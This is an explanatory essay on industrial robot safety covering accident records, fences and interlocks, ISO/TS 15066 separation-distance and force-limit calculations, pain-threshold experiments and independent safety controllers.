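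The Korean study attributes 237 of its 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, and 148 of those to "access to dangerous places or parts". That category does not distinguish accidents caused by carelessness from those caused by poor barriers. The operator who died in 1984 would be counted in it whether or not the rail had gaps. Lee and colleagues link unsafe behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and fatigue, which is plausible but is an interpretation of accident records.

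All these studies show how accidents happen, but not how likely one is, because that requires a count of robots or of the hours people spent near them. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each five-year period from 1998 to 2017, while robot installations worldwide grew several-fold. Layne has no figures for how many American workers were exposed or for how long, so these numbers don't establish that robots became safer. The 1,076 injury claims assembled in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) are also only a count. An early exception came from Sweden, where researchers estimated a rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977.

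A list of accidents also cannot show how many a fence prevented. Suppose a plant without fences would have 100 accidents during production and 10 during maintenance. If fences prevented 95 of the production accidents, 5 would remain, and two-thirds of all accidents would happen during maintenance. A second plant might have the same 5 and 10 with fences that prevented nothing, because its production work was never very dangerous. An investigator who saw only the 15 accidents at each plant could not tell which plant's fences had prevented any.

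### Did the fence fail, or its suspension?

People may have died inside robot cells because the fences did not work, or because the fences worked but the procedures for getting past them failed. The difference matters for any precedent drawn from robots, because failed procedures would count against the way factories lifted the restriction rather than against restriction itself.

A few cases fit the first explanation. Sanderson and colleagues describe a Japanese repairman who climbed a safety fence while the robot was running and died when the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. The American death of 1984 is weaker evidence against fences, because the plant had only a rail with gaps.

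Other accidents began when someone was already inside the fence, so it no longer separated them from the robot. In another of the Japanese deaths, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes a very similar accident in South Korea in September 2026. Staff at a food factory stopped a robotic pallet-loading machine to deal with a fault, then told the workers to leave. They restarted it without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The machine crushed him, and he died four days later. The police are still investigating.

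An interlock that checks only whether the gate is closed cannot protect a worker who shuts it from the inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which reproduces an OSHA accident summary, describes a worker who went into a machine in 2019 to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door from the inside. The robot arm then struck the worker.

The accident counts somewhat support the second explanation, since at least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved maintenance. They do not settle the matter, because the repairman who climbed the fence was also doing maintenance, and Layne's descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain in only about a quarter of cases. However, in the individual cases described here, no robot reached a person standing outside a complete fence.

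Blaming an injury on suspended safeguards can understate the designer's responsibility. Parts jam and sensors get dirty, so a designer can foresee that workers will enter the cell, and can often foresee that they will be in a hurry. Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics manufacturers and found that none considered workers' psychology or job stress. A layout that requires ten entries a shift creates ten opportunities to skip a step. Moving a sensor to where workers can clean it from outside the fence removes some of those opportunities without relying on workers to be more careful.

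Sanderson and colleagues report a trend towards less guarding in some European countries in the 1980s, meant to avoid a false sense of security and to encourage self-discipline among workers. Their comparison of the 1984 accident with four Japanese ones gives reason to doubt that self-discipline would be enough. The victims were all experienced and trained, and they had gone in to fix something they thought was wrong. Five cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but a policy of self-discipline would depend on workers like these.

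A key that each worker carries into the cell could prevent many accidental restarts, because the robot could not run until everyone had left. It would not help when the job requires a person to be near a moving robot. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old worker who adjusted a sensor in a cell in 2018, then asked the operator to restart the cell's three robots to check the fix. The worker watched two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and its arm came down and killed the worker.

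## Sharing space by keeping a safe distance

The worker killed in 2018 had to watch the robots run in order to check a repair. Some production work also requires a person to be near a moving arm.

ISO's technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) describes four methods for letting people and robots share a workspace. Monitored standstill, hand-guided control, and speed and separation monitoring are meant to keep a moving robot from striking anyone. The fourth, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits the harm it can do.

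### Monitored standstill and hand-guided control

Under monitored standstill, the person and the robot take turns. The robot works normally while nobody is in the shared space. When a sensor detects someone entering, the robot stops, but its motors stay powered and hold the arm in position. The person can then load a part into the gripper or inspect a weld. Meanwhile, the control system checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. Once the person has left, the robot can resume without anyone pressing a restart button. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO called this method "safety-rated monitored stop" until its 2025 revision.

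Automatic restart saves time compared with an interlocked gate, but nobody checks that the cell is empty before the robot starts moving again. The sensors have to check this, so they must cover the whole shared space. A light curtain across the entrance would not be enough, because its beams clear as soon as the person has walked through.

In hand-guided control, the person and the robot move together. The robot first comes to a monitored standstill so that the person can approach. The person then grips a handle near the tool, holds down an enabling device like the one on a teach pendant, and steers the arm. The control system checks that the person is still holding the device and that the arm stays below a set speed. If the person lets go, the arm returns to standstill. For example, a robot can carry the weight of a dashboard while a worker guides it into a car body. As in teaching, anyone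 else nearby needs separate protection.

With both methods, the robot does no work of its own while someone is close to it.

### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the robot move independently at the same time, provided that the robot can always stop before it reaches the person. The smallest gap that makes this possible is the protective separation distance, S_p. Sensors measure the actual gap, and the control system slows or stops the robot before the gap becomes smaller than S_p. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from the ISO specification:

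S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person can cover towards the robot before it has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
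- Z_d is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the possible error in the position of the robot.

The person may keep walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so S_h is the person's speed times the total of the reaction and stopping times. S_r is the robot's speed times the reaction time alone. If the robot slows at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so S_s is half the starting speed times the stopping time.

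Designers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second unless the system monitors the person's actual speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021). Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds, and the allowances for intrusion and uncertainty total 0.3 metres. In those 0.4 seconds, the person can walk 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot travels 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The required separation, S_p, is therefore 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 metres.

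The table repeats the calculation for other speeds with the same brakes.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Person's movement (S_h) | Robot's movement (S_r + S_s) | Intrusion and uncertainty | S_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.30 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 2.22 m |

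At 1 metre a second, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the safe distance and the robot's own movement for about a fifth. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, leaving the person less time to walk. But halving its speed to 0.5 metres a second shortens the distance by only a third, because the reaction time and the 0.3 metres allowed for intrusion and uncertainty stay the same. Better brakes can shorten the distance almost as much without slowing the work. If the robot could stop from 1 metre a second in 0.15 seconds, the distance would fall by 0.32 metres.

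Svarny and colleagues calculated a similar distance for a real arm, a KUKA robot with a top speed of 1 metre a second in their set-up. The robot took 0.43 seconds to stop, and S_p came to 1.17 metres, including 0.85 metres for the person's movement. They allowed nothing for intrusion, because nobody could enter the workspace undetected, and they added the size of the body parts around each tracked point separately.

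Much shorter distances are possible, but the assumptions behind them need checking. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate a distance of 0.236 metres, before any allowance for the sensors, for an arm with a top speed of 5 metres a second. They assume that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 0.05 metres. But an arm that braked evenly from 5 metres a second in 0.1 seconds would travel 0.25 metres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres. To meet both assumptions while braking evenly, the arm would have to start at only 1 metre a second.

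The assumed speed of the person matters even more. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres a second, on the grounds that the workspace is small, and this halves S_h. But someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the example robot needs to stop, slightly more than the whole protective distance. The formula also doesn't prevent a person from walking into an arm that has already stopped.

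### A restriction that depends on the sensed state

A fence keeps people out of the same region all day, wherever the robot's arm is. Speed and separation monitoring can allow a movement and then forbid it a second later because someone has stepped closer. The set of permitted actions, A(s), therefore depends on the situation s that the sensors report, whereas a mechanical stop gives the robot one fixed action space, A.

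The formula also shows where the boundary of that set lies. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, solve it for the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Here S is the current gap, v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, and C combines intrusion and uncertainty. The example robot brakes at about 3.3 metres per second squared. It may approach at up to 1 metre per second when the person is 1.19 metres away, 0.78 metres per second at 1 metre, and 0.38 metres per second at 0.7 metres. At 0.46 metres or less, it must not approach at all. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so the arm can move faster when travelling sideways or away.

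Most factories use cruder methods. According to Svarny and colleagues, they typically rely on light curtains, which are "essentially electronic versions of physical fences", or on scanners that monitor two zones. The robot slows down when a person is in the outer zone and stops when a person is in the inner one. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that real installations often have fixed zones or simply detect whether anyone is present. In the paper's own packaging test, the robot stood still when the person was within 0.6 metres, ran at a quarter, half and three-quarters of normal speed as the distance grew, and reached full speed beyond 1.6 metres.

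Fixed zones take up more floor space because they have to allow for every position the arm might be in. When Svarny and colleagues measured a person's distance from the robot's moving parts, the robot had to stop at 1.17 metres. When they measured from its base instead, they had to add the arm's reach of 0.8 metres, which increased the stopping distance to 1.97 metres.

The distance rule frees floor space, but its safety depends on conditions that can change while the robot is running. A fence around the arm's full reach still works if the brakes wear out. Speed and separation monitoring works only if the sensors detect the person, the controller responds within the assumed reaction time, and the brakes stop the arm within the assumed distance. A heavier workpiece can lengthen the actual stopping distance without any visible change to the cell.

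ISO's 2025 revision deals with some of this. Hartmann and colleagues report that it moved the distance formula into a binding annex and added safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. For robots without these functions, the manufacturer must measure stopping performance at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension. The integrator must also tell the user the stopping distances and how many people the application allows for. ISO also sets requirements for how reliable the monitoring must be.

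### Hidden people, faulty sensors and thrown parts

The rule does not protect a person the sensors cannot detect. Suppose someone steps out from behind a stack of pallets 0.8 metres from the example robot, which is approaching at 1 metre a second. In the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop, the two can close a gap of 0.89 metres, so the arm could hit the person before it stops. The integrator can add sensors to remove the blind spot, or program the robot to treat any area it cannot monitor as occupied. The second option is safe but slows the robot even when the unmonitored area is empty.

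The arm can also hide a person from the sensors. Escaida Navarro and colleagues point out that someone approaching a robot increasingly blocks the camera's view of the workspace, which starts to be a problem at about half a metre. By then the example robot should have almost stopped, but if the system loses track of the person, it may treat the space as empty and speed the robot up again. Svarny and colleagues guarded against premature restarts by making their robot slow down immediately but speed up only after a filter had confirmed that the person had left. Escaida Navarro and colleagues suggest covering the arm with proximity sensors, which can detect a person at close range where a camera cannot.

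A sensor fault is easier to handle if the scanner stops sending a signal, because the controller can treat this like an open gate and stop the robot. A faulty scanner that keeps reporting an empty floor is more dangerous, because nothing appears to be wrong. Delays are dangerous too. If the example robot's reaction time rose from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, it would need another 0.52 metres, and a controller that still used the old figure would start braking too late.

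Factories have not been able to rely for safety on the sensors that locate people most precisely. Svarny and colleagues noted in 2019 that the depth cameras they used had no safety rating. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a camera recorded where people walked, but a laser scanner still controlled the stopping. Bajrami and colleagues expect that letting the camera adjust the protected area during operation would be considerably more demanding, because the camera system would then need a safety rating. OSHA also warns that faulty sensors can create extra hazards for workers who enter the cell to correct or replace them.

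Stopping the arm does not stop a part it has already thrown. A part that slips out of a gripper 1 metre above the floor while moving horizontally at 1 metre a second lands about 0.45 metres away, well within the protective distance of 1.19 metres. But OSHA also lists failures of grinding wheels and other power tools, and a fragment of a grinding wheel can fly off at tens of metres a second and cross that distance in a few hundredths of a second. Even if the robot keeps its distance, protecting people from such fragments requires a solid screen or a tool that cannot break in this way.

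### Crowded floors and lost production

On a crowded floor, the rule can keep everyone safe while the robot gets little done. Bajrami and colleagues describe the trade-off an integrator faces in choosing the size of the protected area. A large area lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small area causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder, and heavy-duty robots often cannot brake harder because of the strain on the drive and the workpiece. The best size depends on how many people pass the cell, which nobody knows when the integrator installs it.

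Bajrami and colleagues measured this traffic in two working factory cells. Their camera recorded people's positions over several shifts, and their software distinguished people working at the cell from people passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements against several possible protected areas and calculated how much time each would lose to stops and slower movement. Operators spent most of their time in a small region in front of the workpiece. In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average across the two cells.

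This evidence is useful because it comes from real production, but it covers only two cells, and Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative. The 9 per cent is also only the gain from choosing a better distance, not the total lost by keeping a distance. The researchers could not persuade any other companies to take part, and even the two that did were reluctant to change a safety arrangement that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a survey the researchers cite, 75 per cent of German integrators said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots.

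The 2022 study by Faroni and colleagues comes closer to measuring the slowdown. Ten people assembled parts beside a robot that was moving 16 objects into boxes. When the robot took the shortest paths, the distance rule reduced its average speed to 78.8 per cent of normal, and it finished in 166 seconds. At that average speed, its movements would take about a quarter longer than with nobody there. When the robot instead chose paths and an order of work that kept it farther from the person, its average speed rose to 91.2 per cent of normal and it finished in 135 seconds. The experiment probably understates the slowdown in a factory, because Faroni and colleagues set the person's speed to zero in the formula. Using the usual 1.6 metres a second would have required the robot to slow down more at the same distance.

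The delay also grows with the time people spend near the robot. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025) simulated a person working at a shared table for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Under plain speed and separation monitoring, the robot waited for as long as the person stayed nearby. A robot that kept recalculating its path to avoid slowdowns finished about 60 per cent sooner in the 20-second case. The advantage was smaller in tests on a real arm because the arm, limited to 30 per cent of its maximum speed for safety, often had not reached the new part of its path by the time the person left.

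A different path helps only if the robot has somewhere else to go. If a worker has to hold a bracket while the robot drives a screw into it, the worker's hands must be within a few centimetres of the robot's tool, and the distance rule keeps the arm still until the worker steps back.

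## Allowing contact but limiting its harm

Power and force limiting lets the arm keep working while a person's hands are beside its tool. The arm may touch or bump the worker, as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits ISO sets for each part of the body. The worker's safety no longer depends on preventing contact, but ISO still treats unintended contact as a hazard, and integrators must make it as unlikely as they can.

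### From the first cobot to the light arm

In 1996 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, described a machine they called a cobot. A worker pushed the load, and the cobot turned its wheels to guide the load along a set path. Its motors could steer the machine but not propel it, so it could not drive itself into anyone. It worked more like hand-guided control than like the arms that people now call cobots.

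Those arms move under their own power, so their makers had to limit how hard the arms could hit. Starting in the 1990s, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a series of light arms with sensors that measured the twisting force in each joint. The German manufacturer KUKA turned the design into a commercial product, and the Danish company Universal Robots sold its first light arm in 2008.

Svarny and colleagues list the usual features of such arms: a light structure, soft padding, no gaps that could pinch a finger and sometimes springs in the joints. The controller detects collisions from the motor load or joint sensors and then stops the arm. As a tradeoff, the robot carries less, moves more slowly and repeats its movements less precisely.

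### Brief impacts and clamping

ISO sets different limits for two kinds of contact. In a brief impact, or transient contact, the body part can recoil, as when a robot arm bumps a worker's shoulder in open space. The force rises sharply and then falls. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the arm traps the body part against something, such as a hand against a table. The force builds more slowly and does not fall when the robot stops, because the motors hold the arm in place.

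The force of an impact depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass, but the force of clamping, as in the die-casting accident of 1984, depends on how hard the motors push. Even a very slow arm can therefore crush someone, so a robot that relies on power and force limiting needs limits on both its speed and how hard it can push.

ISO allows a robot to clamp a person's chest with up to 140 newtons of force, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and to hit it with up to twice that force in a brief impact. According to Svarny and colleagues, ISO does not allow a moving robot to strike the head, so the integrator has to protect the head another way.

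Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO kept the body limits when it revised its robot standard in 2025. The limits are in an annex that is not formally binding, but the main text now requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures in their own installation. Integrators do this by having the robot strike or press an instrument whose springs and damping material imitate the body, and they test the worst positions they can find.

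### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

An integrator can program a robot's speed directly, but the force of an impact depends on what the robot hits. ISO therefore gives a formula that converts one into the other. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) explains how ISO derives the formula.

The formula treats the body part as a spring. Compressing a spring of stiffness k until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. When a robot and a body part meet at relative speed v, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where μ is a combined mass. ISO assumes that all of this energy goes into the body part. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives:

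v_max = F_max / √(μk), with μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

- v_max is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the body part.
- F_max is the highest permitted force on that body part.
- k is the stiffness of the body part.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot: half the mass of its moving parts, plus the whole mass of its tool and workpiece.
- μ is the reduced mass of the two together, which is always less than the smaller of m_H and m_R.

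*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's table of body values, which gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram gripper has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is then 8 kilograms, and the speed limit for a brief impact is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres a second. At that speed, the blow would compress the chest by about 11 millimetres and transfer about 1.6 joules.

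If the arm then picks up a 10-kilogram casting, its effective mass doubles to 20 kilograms and the limit falls to about 0.48 metres a second. The table shows the same calculation for other parts of the body.

| Body region | Force limit, brief impact | Stiffness | Body mass | Speed limit, 10 kg robot | Speed limit, 20 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
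| Lower arms and wrists | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s | 1.19 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Lower legs | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.27 m/s |

A free hand can tolerate contact with a fast robot because the hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. For the same reason, doubling the robot's mass hardly changes the speed limit for the hand. But if the hand can't move away, for example because it is resting on a table, the robot clamps it and the listed speed limit no longer protects it.

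The limit also applies to relative speed. If a worker leans towards the 10-kilogram robot at 0.2 metres a second, the arm may approach the worker's chest at no more than 0.43 metres a second.

ISO limits pressure as well as force, and the pressure limit can be stricter when the contact area is small. Svarny and colleagues calculated a speed limit for their KUKA arm, which had 23.9 kilograms of moving parts and no load. They assumed that it might strike the chest with a surface of one square centimetre. The pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre therefore allowed a force of 240 newtons, below the force limit of 280, and this limited the arm to 0.50 metres a second. They ran it at 0.42, less than half its full speed.

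### How researchers measured pain

The limits come partly from experiments on how much force people can take before it hurts. For *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in metalworking firms. A machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.4 centimetres across, against 29 places on each person's body. At most of them, the force rose by 5 newtons a second until the participant pressed a button to signal that the pressure had just become painful. The researchers repeated each measurement three times. They avoided the eyes, the larynx and women's breasts, and left out the feet because workers wear safety shoes.

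The median participant felt pain at 15 newtons on the jaw muscle and at 58 newtons on the pad of the index finger. On the finger, the pain threshold ranged from 35 newtons or less for the most sensitive tenth of participants to 102 or more for the least sensitive tenth. Muttray and colleagues found only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, none of them after the first measurement at a site.

According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, these results went into ISO/TS 15066. Earlier guide values had come from literature studies and scattered laboratory tests.

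The Mainz experiment covered only slow clamping by a small, fairly hard object. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO estimated its limits for blunt contact from the literature and considers them preliminary. The 280-newton limit in the chest example is one of these estimates.

Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the estimates with measurements on 112 people at 28 sites on the body. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, roughly the effective mass of a light robot, against the body. They raised the speed in steps of 0.05 metres a second (0.01 for the head) until the participant said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before the impact. To test clamping, the researchers slowly pressed a plunger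 into the body with a hand crank. Their blunt contact surface was a foam disc 3 centimetres across. None of the tests injured anyone.

They proposed limits of 110 newtons in an impact and 80 in clamping for the breastbone, far below ISO's 280 and 140 for the chest, and 250 and 150 for the back of the hand, close to ISO's 280 and 140. Across all sites, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in clamping, so ISO's factor of two looks reasonable as an average.

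If the formula used 110 newtons for the chest instead of 280, the speed limit for the 10-kilogram robot would fall from 0.63 to 0.25 metres a second. The difference between the two forces may be partly due to the disc, since a small surface hurts at a lower force than a broad one, but it is still a reason to treat the chest limit with caution.

The pressure limits are uncertain too. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz clamping test on 11 people with the same kind of plunger. The Mainz pressures were nearly three times as high as theirs on average, and almost seven times as high at the abdomen. The sensor film did not cover the corners of the plunger, where pressure tends to be highest, so both teams had to estimate the pressure there. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 90 Korean men at 15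 places on the body, with results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues. If the Mainz estimates were too high, the pressure limits that ISO based on them are too lenient.

Contact within ISO's limits can still be painful. Behrens and colleagues explain that ISO's clamping pressures correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the participants would already have reported pain at those pressures. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* likewise found that participants began to feel pain below ISO's values, but they could bear more than those values, and very few had even minor bruises.

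### Collision tests and sharp tools

All these experiments used rounded or padded surfaces, but many factory tools are sharp. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which DLR deliberately caused collisions with a light robot arm. DLR fitted the arm with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle and drove them into soft material, including lamb tissue and artificial skin. In some tests, the researchers let the robot touch a human arm under controlled conditions.

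Without collision detection, the tools cut or punctured the soft tissue deeply. When the robot limited its speed and force and stopped on contact, the forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries. DLR concluded that a robot working with people needs force and torque sensors, limits on speed and energy, and tools without sharp edges.

The warning about sharp edges is needed even after such a good result, because a blade leaves very little margin. If the tip of a knife touches the skin over one square millimetre, a force of only 2.4 newtons reaches the limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre that Svarny and colleagues used. That force is less than a hundredth of the 280 newtons that ISO allows on the chest. The robot must also detect the contact and stop before the blade goes in, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 5 millimetres in a hundredth of a second.

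ISO therefore does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a robot that may touch people. The integrator can round off an edge, enlarge the contact surface or cover it with something soft. These measures don't work for a knife that has to cut, so a robot that uses one needs a guard or a safe distance from people while the blade is exposed.

A blunt but rigid tool can also cause injury. Hamrikova and colleagues describe a chess tournament in Moscow at which a robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger. The supplier said that the arm had power and force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues blame the way the system was put together, with a rigid gripper, no sensors to detect a person, and an inadequate risk assessment. ISO's force limits come from tests on adults, so they would have been a poor guide for a child's finger in any case.

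### Is pain the right limit?

A robot that must not cause pain has to move more slowly than one that is allowed to leave a bruise. Park and colleagues give two reasons for basing the limit on pain rather than injury. Nobody has accurate data on the force at which mild injuries begin, partly because injuring volunteers to find out would be unethical. Pain also begins at a lower force than injury, so a limit based on pain should prevent both.

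Behrens and colleagues, who measured pain thresholds themselves, doubt that this justifies the loss of productivity. They want standards bodies to discuss allowing slight injuries. Early studies suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Because the permitted speed rises in proportion to the permitted force, allowing such injuries would let robots move much faster.

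Their results give reason for caution about this proposal. ISO's limit of 280 newtons for the chest is already about two and a half times the 110 newtons they recommend for the breastbone. If bruising begins at three times the pain threshold, ISO's limit is already close to that point. They also know of only one pilot study that examined the onset of injury in several people, which is weak evidence for tripling a limit.

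The limits may be too high for some workers, because people who volunteer for a pain experiment are not typical. Muttray and colleagues report that some people who enquired about the study declined because they were afraid of pain. They reply that people who work with robots are probably also less anxious about a light squeeze. This is plausible for metalworkers, who had higher pain thresholds than the other participants at most sites, but less so for a worker who has no say in whether a robot is installed at the next bench.

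Muttray and colleagues tested only healthy people and warn against applying the results to those who are ill. Someone who bleeds easily could get a serious bruise from a contact that barely hurts.

Tolerance for contact also varies with sex and age. Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. For the breastbone, their model would give an impact limit of about 77 newtons for a group of women and 133 for a group of men. Park and colleagues found that men under 30 felt pain at lower pressures than older men, about a third lower at some sites on the body. ISO could set its limits for the most sensitive groups, but robots would then have to move more slowly around everyone.

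More experiments will not automatically settle the pain thresholds, because researchers still need an agreed way to combine results from different studies. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 participants, compared its results with earlier ones and found that the results varied considerably because each study had used different contact conditions.

### When a safe robot is too slow

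Slowing an arm from 2 metres a second to 0.5 increases the time it takes to cover a metre from half a second to two seconds. For a factory that wants as many parts an hour as possible, this delay may cancel the benefit of removing the fence. The delay matters less when the person sets the pace. If a worker takes 20 seconds to fit a part, the robot can fetch the next one slowly without delaying anyone.

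Some of the slowness comes from the formula. Benzi and colleagues criticise its assumption that the body part absorbs all the energy, since real collisions are partly elastic. They also criticise the rule of always counting half the mass of the robot's moving parts, since its effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. Both assumptions usually make the speed limit lower than it needs to be. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and in simulations of two robots it allowed higher speeds within ISO's limits. In the chest example, however, halving the robot's effective mass from 20 to 10 kilograms raises the speed limit by only 29 per cent.

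An integrator can also combine force limits with distance monitoring. Svarny and colleagues let their robot arm run at full speed until the person came near, then slowed it to 0.42 metres a second. They stopped it only if the person's head came within 0.6 metres. On a simple task of moving objects, this was the fastest of the five arrangements they tested for sharing the space.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that distance monitoring or a fence will often remain the better choice for fast work. They also expect the compulsory force measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. Power and force limiting is therefore most useful when a person and a robot must work within reach of each other and speed matters less.

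### Restricting consequences instead of places

A fence or a distance rule restricts a robot's movements based on where the arm and the person are, while power and force limiting restricts them based on what would happen if the two made contact. For example, an arm with a padded gripper may swing past a worker's chest at 0.5 metres a second, but the same swing would break the limit at 2 metres a second, or with a bare screwdriver in the gripper.

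In the notation used earlier, the method caps the harm, h(a,s). It also removes fast movements from the action space, but the maximum speed depends on the limit on harm. An engineer who changes the tool or the payload therefore has to repeat the calculations and measurements, even if the arm follows the same path.

A restriction of this kind needs an agreed measure of harm, as it would in any other field, including software. An engineer can place a fence without knowing how much force a chest can take. To set a force limit, ISO needed a quantity that instruments can record and that rises with injury. Force and pressure do this fairly well for blunt contact. ISO also needed data on how people respond to them, and the experiments still disagree by a factor of two or more for some parts of the body.

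ISO also had to decide how much harm is acceptable, which no experiment can settle. It could equally have used the Mainz data to set a limit at which one person in ten feels pain or one at which three in four do. Limits on force also address only physical harm. Working beside a moving arm can be stressful, and Hamrikova and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed method for assessing such psychological risks.

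## Limits that do not depend on the robot's program

A steel stop can keep an arm out of a walkway, but slowing the arm when someone approaches or limiting how hard it pushes requires a control system. The main strength of a fence is that it works whatever the task program commands. To preserve that strength, robot makers put these limits on a second controller that does not accept commands from the task program. Otherwise, a software fault might disable the limits along with everything else.

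### How a safety controller overrules the task program

Many robots also have an ordinary "soft limit", a setting in the main controller meant to keep a joint from moving beyond a certain point. The robot maker Yamaha warns in a controller manual that its soft limit is not a safety function, and tells users to protect people with mechanical stoppers. If the same computer plans the movement and enforces the limit, one fault can affect both.

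An independent safety controller has its own processors and its own measurements of the arm. Suppose a programmer mistypes a coordinate, so that the task program sends the arm into a walkway. In a typical design, the command would go like this:

1. The task program tells the main controller to move the tool to the mistaken point.
2. The main controller plans a path and sends each joint's motor drive a new target every few milliseconds.
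3. The drives feed current to the motors, and the arm starts to move.
4. Sensors measure the angle of each joint and send the readings to two separate channels of the safety controller.
5. Each channel works out where the tool is and how fast it is moving, using stored dimensions of the arm and tool. It compares the results with the stored limits.
6. The channels also compare their results with each other.
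7. If either channel finds that the arm has crossed a limit, or if the two disagree, the safety controller orders the drives to brake and then cuts the motor power. Either channel can cut the power alone.

The safety controller never receives the task program, so it would stop the arm in the same way whether the cause was a faulty drive or a corrupted file.

The duplicate channels serve the same purpose as the second switch on an interlocked gate. If one sensor sticks, the readings soon differ, and the safety controller stops the arm because it cannot always determine which sensor is wrong.

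A software limit can have almost any shape, so it can keep the arm out of a walkway that crosses one corner of a cell, which joint stops cannot do. But many of these limits act only after the arm has crossed the boundary. A tool moving at 1 metre per second travels another 15 centimetres if the system takes 0.05 seconds to react and the arm then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The integrator has to set the boundary at least that far from the walkway.

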